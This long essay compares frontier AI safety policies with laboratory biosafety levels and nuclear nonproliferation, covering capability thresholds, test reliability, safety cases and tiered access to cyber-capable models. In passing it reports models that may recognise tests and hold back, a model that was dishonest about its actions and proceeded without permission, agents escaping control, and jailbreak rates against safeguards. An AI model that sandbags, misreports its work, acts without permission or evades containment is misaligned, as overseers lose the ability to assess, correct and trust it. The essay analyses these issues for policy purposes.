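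At first an ASL described both a model and the precautions around it. In October 2024 Anthropic separated the two, using capability thresholds to describe what a model could do and ASLs to describe only the safeguards. This brought the scheme closer to biology, where risk groups and biosafety levels are separate. In its announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company called the principle "proportional protection".

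The order of events still differed, because a developer trains the model first and only then runs most of the tests that show which thresholds it has crossed. Someone can steal the weights as soon as they exist, and staff may already be using the model. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had two unreleased successors to Mythos 5, and that its staff used the stronger one heavily to write software and automate engineering.

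A model's safety level can change after testing. A known pathogen changes little from month to month, but a developer can make a model more capable with further training, better tools or more time to work on each answer. For this reason, Anthropic's 2024 policy called for new tests after six months of such improvements, even if nobody had trained a larger model.

An untested model is more like an unidentified patient sample than a labeled vial. Labs handle such samples at BSL-2 by default, which makes sense because most contain nothing more dangerous than that level is meant for. But developers build each new frontier model to be more capable than the last, so the precautions used for the previous model are a poor default for the new one.

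### Experiments that create an unexpected danger

Biologists, like AI developers, occasionally discover a danger only after creating it. Around 2000, Australian researchers altered the mousepox virus to make mice infertile, hoping to control mouse plagues. Instead, the virus killed mice that should have survived, including some they had vaccinated. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but scientists worried that someone could alter a human virus in a similar way. The team published its result in 2001.

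The mousepox paper is one of four that *Biological Risk Assessment* cites for "unanticipated enhanced virulence" in engineered organisms. The CDC and NIH concluded that risk assessment has to continue throughout the research, because important information about a newly engineered organism may not exist when the work starts.

Ten years later, two teams produced strains of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The dispute that followed was about experiments whose results scientists could foresee. A US advisory board first asked journals to withhold details, then largely reversed its advice. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments for about a year. In 2014 the US government suspended funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS, and in 2017 it lifted the suspension and introduced a new review process. Opponents of the experiments thought no benefit justified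 the risk of an escape. Supporters said the work helped them recognise dangerous strains in nature, and that broad rules would delay ordinary vaccine research.

American officials tried to make the decision earlier. Their May 2024 guidance, which Texas Tech University summarises for its researchers, sorted experiments for review by the type of result. This works only if someone expects the result. The mousepox team was trying to sterilise mice, and would probably have said honestly that it foresaw nothing dangerous. But two other immunologists argued in the year the mousepox paper appeared that earlier papers had made the outcome predictable. Whether a danger is foreseen depends partly on who looks for it, which is a reason to have someone outside the project check beforehand.

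Biologists so rarely make a virus far more dangerous than they intended that such cases become famous, whereas AI developers expect to find unplanned abilities in every large model. Laboratory rules can treat these surprises as exceptions that prompt a new assessment, but rules for AI have to assume from the start that they will happen.

### What a clean test leaves

Tests reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it. Suppose that before testing there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has crossed some threshold, and that the test catches 80 per cent of models that have crossed it and never raises a false alarm. Out of 25 such models, five would be over the threshold, and the test would catch four. The other 21 would pass, including one that is over the threshold. A clean result therefore leaves a risk of 1 in 21, about 4.8 per cent.

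In general, if p is the chance before the test and s is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, the chance after a clean result is

p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

| Chance before the test | Test catches 50% | Test catches 80% | Test catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 4.8% |

The same test is much less reassuring about a model that was probably dangerous to begin with. If each new model is more capable than the last, p rises, and each pass on the same test is less reassuring than the one before. The risk also accumulates across models, so if ten models each pass with a remaining risk of 4.8 per cent, and the risks are independent, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one of them is over the threshold.

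A second test would cut the remaining risk from 4.8 to about 1 per cent if it also caught 80 per cent of dangerous models and its misses were independent of the first test's. If both tests missed the same models, the second would add nothing. That could happen if a model recognised that it was being tested and held back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limits of its analysis that the company's models might notice tests more often than the company believes, and that abilities might change suddenly with scale.

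Biologists get misleading clean results too. Animals infected with *Coxiella burnetii* or the bacterium that causes tularaemia rarely infect their cagemates, but both organisms have infected many laboratory workers. *Biological Risk Assessment* therefore treats spread between animals as reliable evidence of danger, but not its absence as evidence of safety. Biologists can at least estimate p from decades of recorded infections. Developers of a new model have to guess p from the last few models, and s is hard to estimate because nobody has a collection of models known to be dangerous to try the test on. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi added that no team of testers can find everything that internet users will find after release, so developers should set thresholds with a margin.

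### Safeguards before a firm answer

A developer can apply the stronger safeguards without proof that a model needs them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, and stronger protection against theft of the weights.

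OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to such harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during its development. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, again without definite evidence that it had reached the threshold.

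Of the 25 models, 21 passed, and only one of those needs safeguards. Adding safeguards to all 21 is worthwhile if leaving the dangerous model unprotected would do more than 20 times as much harm as adding unnecessary safeguards to one model. The ratio is surely far higher for a biological catastrophe. It might not be for a less serious danger, and some of the harm from unnecessary safeguards would fall on customers with legitimate questions about biology.

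Precautions at release come too late for a model graded Critical, because that grade calls for safeguards during development, and a developer can apply those only if it recognises the danger before the model is finished. OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it announced that the model was. OpenAI staff were already working with the model by August.

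### Forecasts and tests along the way

Developers have tried to get earlier warning of dangers by tying tests to growth in effective compute, which is the number of training operations adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for comprehensive tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. OpenAI's draft framework of late 2023 called for tests at every twofold increase, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. For a model with 16 times the effective compute of the last one tested, the fourfold rule would require tests at two points and the twofold rule at four.

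An early commentary, *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, argued that even a fourfold gap in compute might be too wide. Researchers had found that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the request, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so something dangerous might appear within a threefold increase or less. Because in-context learning is a general skill rather than a hazard, the example shows that sudden change is possible but doesn't show how often it happens.

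Training compute has also become a weaker guide to a model's capabilities. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A forecast based on training compute would miss those gains.

Testing during training narrows the gap further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies typically provide for tests before deployment, during training and afterwards. Developers can test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals, and stop the run if one fails. But a partly trained model usually performs worse than the finished one, so passing a test at a checkpoint is weak evidence that the finished model will pass. Stopping the run also leaves developers with a dangerous file to secure, because the checkpoint that failed has already been saved.

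In late 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed thresholds based on a quantity that developers can predict better than particular abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they favour perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. A perplexity of 10 means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. The score tends to improve smoothly as compute grows, so a company could estimate before a training run whether it would cross the limit, and would first have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

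The proposal would restore something like the biologist's order of work, but perplexity doesn't measure danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that companies can't easily compare their scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

### What became of Anthropic's levels

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy tied the levels to a promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025, described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which replaced it on 24 February, keeps the levels mainly as a name for the safeguards Anthropic already uses. For abilities that models have yet to reach, the company now thinks a fixed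 list of controls is "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make.

The new policy sets four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, the opportunity for an AI system to sabotage its own developer's work, and the automation of research. For novel weapons, Anthropic thinks every developer should be able to make a strong case that even a well-funded group couldn't misuse or steal the model. In its own plan, Anthropic promises only to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 and extend them to more uses.

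| | Laboratory biosafety | Anthropic, 2023 to early 2026 | Anthropic since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When assessors learn the danger | Mostly before work starts | Mostly after training | Mostly after training |
| Safeguards at the highest levels | The manual describes BSL-4 in full | A full list only up to ASL-3 | An argument in place of a list |
| Who decides | Laboratory head, with review by a biosafety committee | Company leaders | Chief executive and a designated officer, with board approval in some cases |
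| If safeguards aren't ready | The committee can refuse approval | The company had promised to pause | The company promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |

Anthropic attributes the last change to a collective action problem. If it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It still promises to delay if it has a significant lead, or strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier can show that catastrophic risk is contained. In place of the older promise, the policy requires a public roadmap of goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review of the report in some circumstances.

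The August 2026 *Risk Report* lists further changes to Anthropic's thresholds for automated research and novel weapons, six months after the company wrote them. In biology, experts revise the biosafety manual about once a decade. Frequent revision may be sensible when knowledge changes this quickly, but it makes a threshold less useful as a promise. Outsiders can't tell whether the company changed the threshold because it had learned something or because a model was about to cross it.

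The new policy is closer to biosafety than the old one was in that it relies on reasoned assessment, as the CDC's manual does. People who picture biosafety as a fixed scale from one to four underestimate how much judgement it involves. But a laboratory that has finished its assessment chooses among four sets of precautions that engineers know how to build, whereas Anthropic's staff would still have to invent the precautions.

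### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI called for a different remedy in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The proposal would require structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. It builds on the safety case, a practice AI researchers took from safety-critical industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea from deploying a model to developing one.

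OpenAI's guidelines say developers should show that the training doesn't reward cheating, that the model can't escape its test environment, and that monitors will catch misbehavior. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese reporter 卜, describes the procedure. A colleague outside the group that wrote the safety case writes a dissenting report on its flaws, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If someone finds a new flaw that undermines the safety case, such as a security hole, the company pauses every run that relied on that case.

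This approach handles the gap between training and testing better than biosafety levels do, because a developer can argue that containment is sound without knowing exactly how capable the model will be. Hospital laboratories handle unidentified samples on the same principle. The dissenting report also makes someone responsible for asking whether an outcome like the mousepox result was predictable.

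But containment is only safe up to some level of model ability, so the argument can't ignore capability altogether. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training system, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and it trains frontier models without live internet access. Those tests show whether containment holds against today's models, but the training run is meant to produce a stronger one. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

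The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the September guidelines left out internal and external deployment. By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. The reviewers still mostly worked for OpenAI. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess models during training and internal use. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but said the arrangement fell short of the employee-like access Sam Altman had promised. A university's biosafety committee also consists largely of the institution's own people, but institutions that take NIH money must follow NIH rules on genetic engineering, and no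 funder has similar power over an AI company.

### Promises about levels that nobody has defined

People who value tiers care less about how accurate the grades are than about when a company commits itself. The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* approves of companies deciding in advance, and in public, what a test result would make them do. A company that waits until it has a valuable model will find reasons to release it. The release of Opus 4 is the best evidence for this view, since Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 rules before it had a model that might need them, and then applied them at some cost. Anthropic counts the policy's pressure to finish safeguards on time among its successes.

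The roadmap keeps some of that pressure. Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that finds ways around its biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, ahead of its January 2027 deadline. Goals like this are easier to check than a vague level, but missing one would not stop a training run.

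Critics object that the tiers lacked detail where it mattered most. By 2025 Anthropic had thresholds beyond ASL-3 but had not published the full safeguards for them. In 2026 it said it couldn't give highly specific detail in advance about either the tests or the safeguards. That is probably true, because laboratories can describe BSL-4 only after decades of handling Ebola and similar viruses, and no developer has comparable experience of AI beyond the present frontier.

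A blank level can still bind a company if the rule is that nobody trains past the threshold until the safeguards exist. Under that rule, ignorance about the next level delays training, whereas without it the decision falls to whoever is in charge at the time. The loss of the unconditional pause therefore seems more serious than the loss of the lists. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy positions, made the same complaint in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list in which Calvin wrote that the new policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop".

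Anthropic's answer about competitors is strongest for misuse, where one more model can add little risk. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, which lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The answer is weaker for accidents inside a company, because each careless site adds its own risk. A laboratory in Boston doesn't make anyone safer by relaxing its precautions because one in another city has done so. The same holds for a model that might escape from its developer's servers or sabotage the company's research, unless a pause would actually let a more careless developer take the lead.

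Companies have also held models back when no safety tier required it. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done and continued tasks without asking permission. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, gave OpenAI credit for this, but Altman described it as a normal business decision about a model that users wouldn't have liked. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old at the time, so waiting would have done OpenAI little harm.

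## Whether broad civilian benefits break the comparison

Restricting most frontier models for years would sacrifice far more benefits than OpenAI's cancellation of a single release, since people use the same models to write software, draft contracts and look for new drugs. Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that the nuclear comparison puts too much weight on AI in weapons and too little on the prosperity AI could bring.

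A technology with many good uses can still be as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, though people who raise this objection may mean that it can't. Chlorine makes drinking water safe, but the German army also used it to kill soldiers at Ypres in 1915.

People who say AI's broad civilian benefits break the comparison may mean that restricting AI would mean losing some of those benefits, which is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule causes 10,000 deaths a year by delaying useful products. It would still save lives on average if it cut the yearly chance of a disaster that kills ten million people by more than 0.1 percentage points. With larger benefits, the rule would have to cut that chance by more, but the benefits don't change the chance of disaster unless they are themselves a defence, as when Mozilla used Claude to repair Firefox.

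### How widely people use each technology

Nuclear reactors supplied 9 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025, down from about 17 per cent in the mid-1990s, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). Their output was a record 2,702 terawatt-hours, but other sources had grown faster. The association represents the industry, but its opponents use nearly the same numbers. Brinkman (2025), writing for the anti-nuclear group WISE in *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2025 Nuclear energy worldwide in decline*, gives a share of 9.0 per cent for 2024 and a peak of 17.5 per cent in 1996.

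AI already reaches more people directly. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people, about a tenth of the world's population, used ChatGPT every week. In 2026 roughly a fifth of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. These figures are a much weaker measure of dependence than a share of electricity. A weekly user may have asked for one recipe, while France gets most of its electricity from reactors and could not function without them. Horowitz and Kahn are still right that AI has a far wider range of uses.

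The number of people who use AI is a poor guide to how much they would lose under a particular restriction. Few people who use ChatGPT want to break into a hardened operating system, so they would lose almost nothing under a rule confined to that ability. They would lose much more under MIRI's draft treaty, because it would stop training runs of the size used for the ordinary open models of 2025, and with them any improvements in translation or medicine that larger runs might bring.

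### What slow reactors cost

Nuclear power is the best-studied example of the harm that restricting a technology can do. Coal smoke damages hearts and lungs, and reactors produce none. Critics of nuclear regulation say that American officials kept changing safety rules while plants were under construction, so builders had to redo finished work, and utilities burned coal instead.

There is good evidence that nuclear power saves lives. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in The Lancet in 2007 that coal power in Europe killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and gas about 3, while nuclear power killed far fewer than one. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated in 2013 that reactors had prevented about 1.8 million deaths since 1971. After the Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close its reactors, and Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya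 Jha estimated that this caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

By a rough calculation, if reactors had kept their 17 per cent share of the world's electricity, they would have produced about 2,400 more terawatt-hours in 2025. At Markandya and Wilkinson's rates, that much nuclear power would prevent about 60,000 deaths a year if it replaced coal, or about 7,000 if it replaced gas. Even if it replaced gas, it would also avoid about 1.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, judging by the World Nuclear Association's estimate for existing reactors.

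It is harder to show that regulation caused the loss. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because demand for electricity had slowed and borrowing had become expensive. Construction times also vary for reasons that have little to do with safety rules. Of the reactors that joined the grid in 2025, one in China took 62 months to build and one in India took 163. The association links the Chinese speed to building standard designs in series. The rules may also explain part of nuclear power's low death rate, so the rate might have been higher under looser regulation.

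Accidents also hold back nuclear power. World nuclear output fell sharply in 2011 and 2012 after Fukushima, so a rule that prevented one such accident might have kept more reactors running than it stopped from being built. But the critics are right that a cautious regulator can cause deaths that nobody attributes to it.

The harm from delaying AI is harder to estimate than the harm from delaying nuclear power, because nuclear power would have replaced a fuel with a known death rate. Nobody knows which drug a delayed model would have helped researchers find, or how soon they would have found it with a weaker model. The nuclear example is therefore a good reason to take the harm from AI restrictions into account, but it can't be used to estimate that harm.

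### Atoms for Peace

Governments also promoted nuclear technology for its civilian benefits, so such benefits alone do not set AI apart. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give some of their fissile material to an international agency for use in farming, medicine and electricity generation. His speech launched the Atoms for Peace programme. The next year Lewis Strauss, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter".

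The United States shared civilian nuclear facilities partly to win influence abroad. Carl Robichaud, who directs grants on nuclear risk, writes in the magazine Asterisk that this trade helped many countries get the physical means to make bomb fuel.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and in return they kept what the treaty calls an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Robichaud points out that this right can include their own plants for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. A country can therefore obey the rules and still be, in his phrase, "a screw's turn" from a weapon.

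The case of India, which never joined the treaty, showed how little a promise of peaceful use could guarantee. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water, which slows the neutrons inside. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier insisted on the kind of inspections that later became standard. Indian scientists extracted plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel in their own plant and used it in a nuclear device that they exploded in May 1974.

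India called the device it tested in 1974 a "peaceful nuclear explosive". The description had some basis, because American engineers had set off nuclear explosions to test whether they could dig harbours, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty mentions peaceful explosions. Canada rejected the explanation and ended its nuclear cooperation with India. Exporting countries then drew up a "trigger list" of goods they would sell only under inspection, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

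Before 1974, nuclear exporters distinguished peaceful from military use largely by what the buyer said it would do. Afterwards they relied more on things that inspectors could count. An AI customer's signed statement that it will use a model only for defence is the kind of promise exporters relied on before 1974.

### Drawing the line inside one model

Civilian and dangerous uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology, because model weights have no equivalent of an enrichment level for inspectors to measure. In computer security, defenders and attackers both look for flaws. A defender may then write a proof of concept, a program that exploits the flaw, to confirm that the problem is real and worth fixing first, and an attacker can use the same program to break in. A user can also split a forbidden job into harmless-looking parts and spread them across several accounts, as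 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges.

In another respect, civilian uses are easier to separate from dangerous ones with AI than with a reactor. A company that runs a model on its own servers can read each request, give one customer help that it refuses another, and change those decisions the next day. Canada had no such control over the reactor it supplied to India once it was built. Publishing a model's weights gives up this control, much as delivering the reactor did.

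Robichaud doubts that separating peaceful from military use is the main problem with AI, because safety experts worry just as much about civilian systems that escape control. Checking customers' identities would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because no malicious customer was behind them.

### Keeping the strongest functions for a few

OpenAI's Daybreak programme is trying to separate the uses of a single model by sorting its users. Most customers get GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, while approved defenders can apply for Daybreak Blue, which relaxes them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a higher level, Daybreak Red, for specialised models that the company has trained to refuse less. Applicants prove their identity and sign legal statements about how they will use the model. From September 2026, individuals also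 need a physical security key to log in.

At first OpenAI limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the organisations.

OpenAI has measured how often its models complete the same kinds of task at each level:

| Task | Model | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
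|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a proof-of-concept exploit | GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% | |
| Simulate an authorised attack | GPT-6 Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% | |
| Advanced requests, such as chaining exploits | GPT-6 Astra | | 3.5% | |
| Advanced requests, such as chaining exploits | GPT-5.6 Sol, or GPT-5.6-Cyber at the Red level | 1.5% | 2.0% | 95.0% |

These figures show that a company can make one model behave very differently for different customers. But they come from OpenAI's own tests, which measure whether the permissions work as designed. They don't measure how well the company chooses who receives them, or how easily someone without permissions could get around the safeguards.

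Outsiders can try to talk a model out of its refusals, which researchers call jailbreaking. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of cyber requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol (*Path to Astra*, 2026). If each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting through within eight tries. Real attackers also face separate programs that block dangerous answers, and OpenAI can ban accounts that keep trying.

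Four private firms tested Astra with those extra layers in place and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI found new ones in its own searches and says it has addressed them, but it thinks some broad jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. British government testers got past the earlier safeguards on GPT-5.5 for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI gave them, Digital Watch reports.

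Anthropic divided one model into two versions, Fable 5 for the public and the less restricted Mythos 5. The company said that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request. A narrower jailbreak still led to the government's ban in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

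People outside the approved group can also get access. On the day Anthropic announced the restricted Mythos Preview, a small group in a private online forum reportedly got into it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company was investigating whether the group got in through a contractor. The group reportedly didn't use the model for hacking, but a criminal gang with the same access would have had the functions that Anthropic was trying to withhold.

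### What honest users pay

Tighter safeguards also block legitimate work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the safeguards on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with a set of biology requests. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2 per cent, but it also refused 4.7 per cent of the harmless ones, up from 1 per cent.

Programmers had the same problem with Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". According to The Decoder, the filter that Anthropic added after the ban rejects harmless programming tasks even more often.

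The ban shows that if a company can't tell its users apart, it may have to cut them all off. The ban applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality on the spot, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*.

Defenders with access to AI models have done useful work. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a review by two EU cybersecurity bodies, in which software maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent as genuine. The reviewers used several companies' models, so the result can't be credited to OpenAI alone. Poland's national cyber team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik router software, which the manufacturer has fixed. These are good reasons to give defenders access. Evidence that denying access to others has prevented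 attacks would be much harder to collect, because nobody can count attacks that did not happen.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason to widen the group, since Fortune reports that the company regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. That may help hospitals and small agencies get access sooner, but it also gives OpenAI a reason to approve doubtful applicants.

Governments could come to resent the division. India refused to join the nuclear treaty largely because it gave five states privileges that it denied to everyone else. In June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for American organisations. OpenAI has admitted NATO, several European agencies and Ukraine to its programme, and says it is limiting access in places it considers high-risk. A government that OpenAI and Anthropic turn away can download GLM-5.3 instead.
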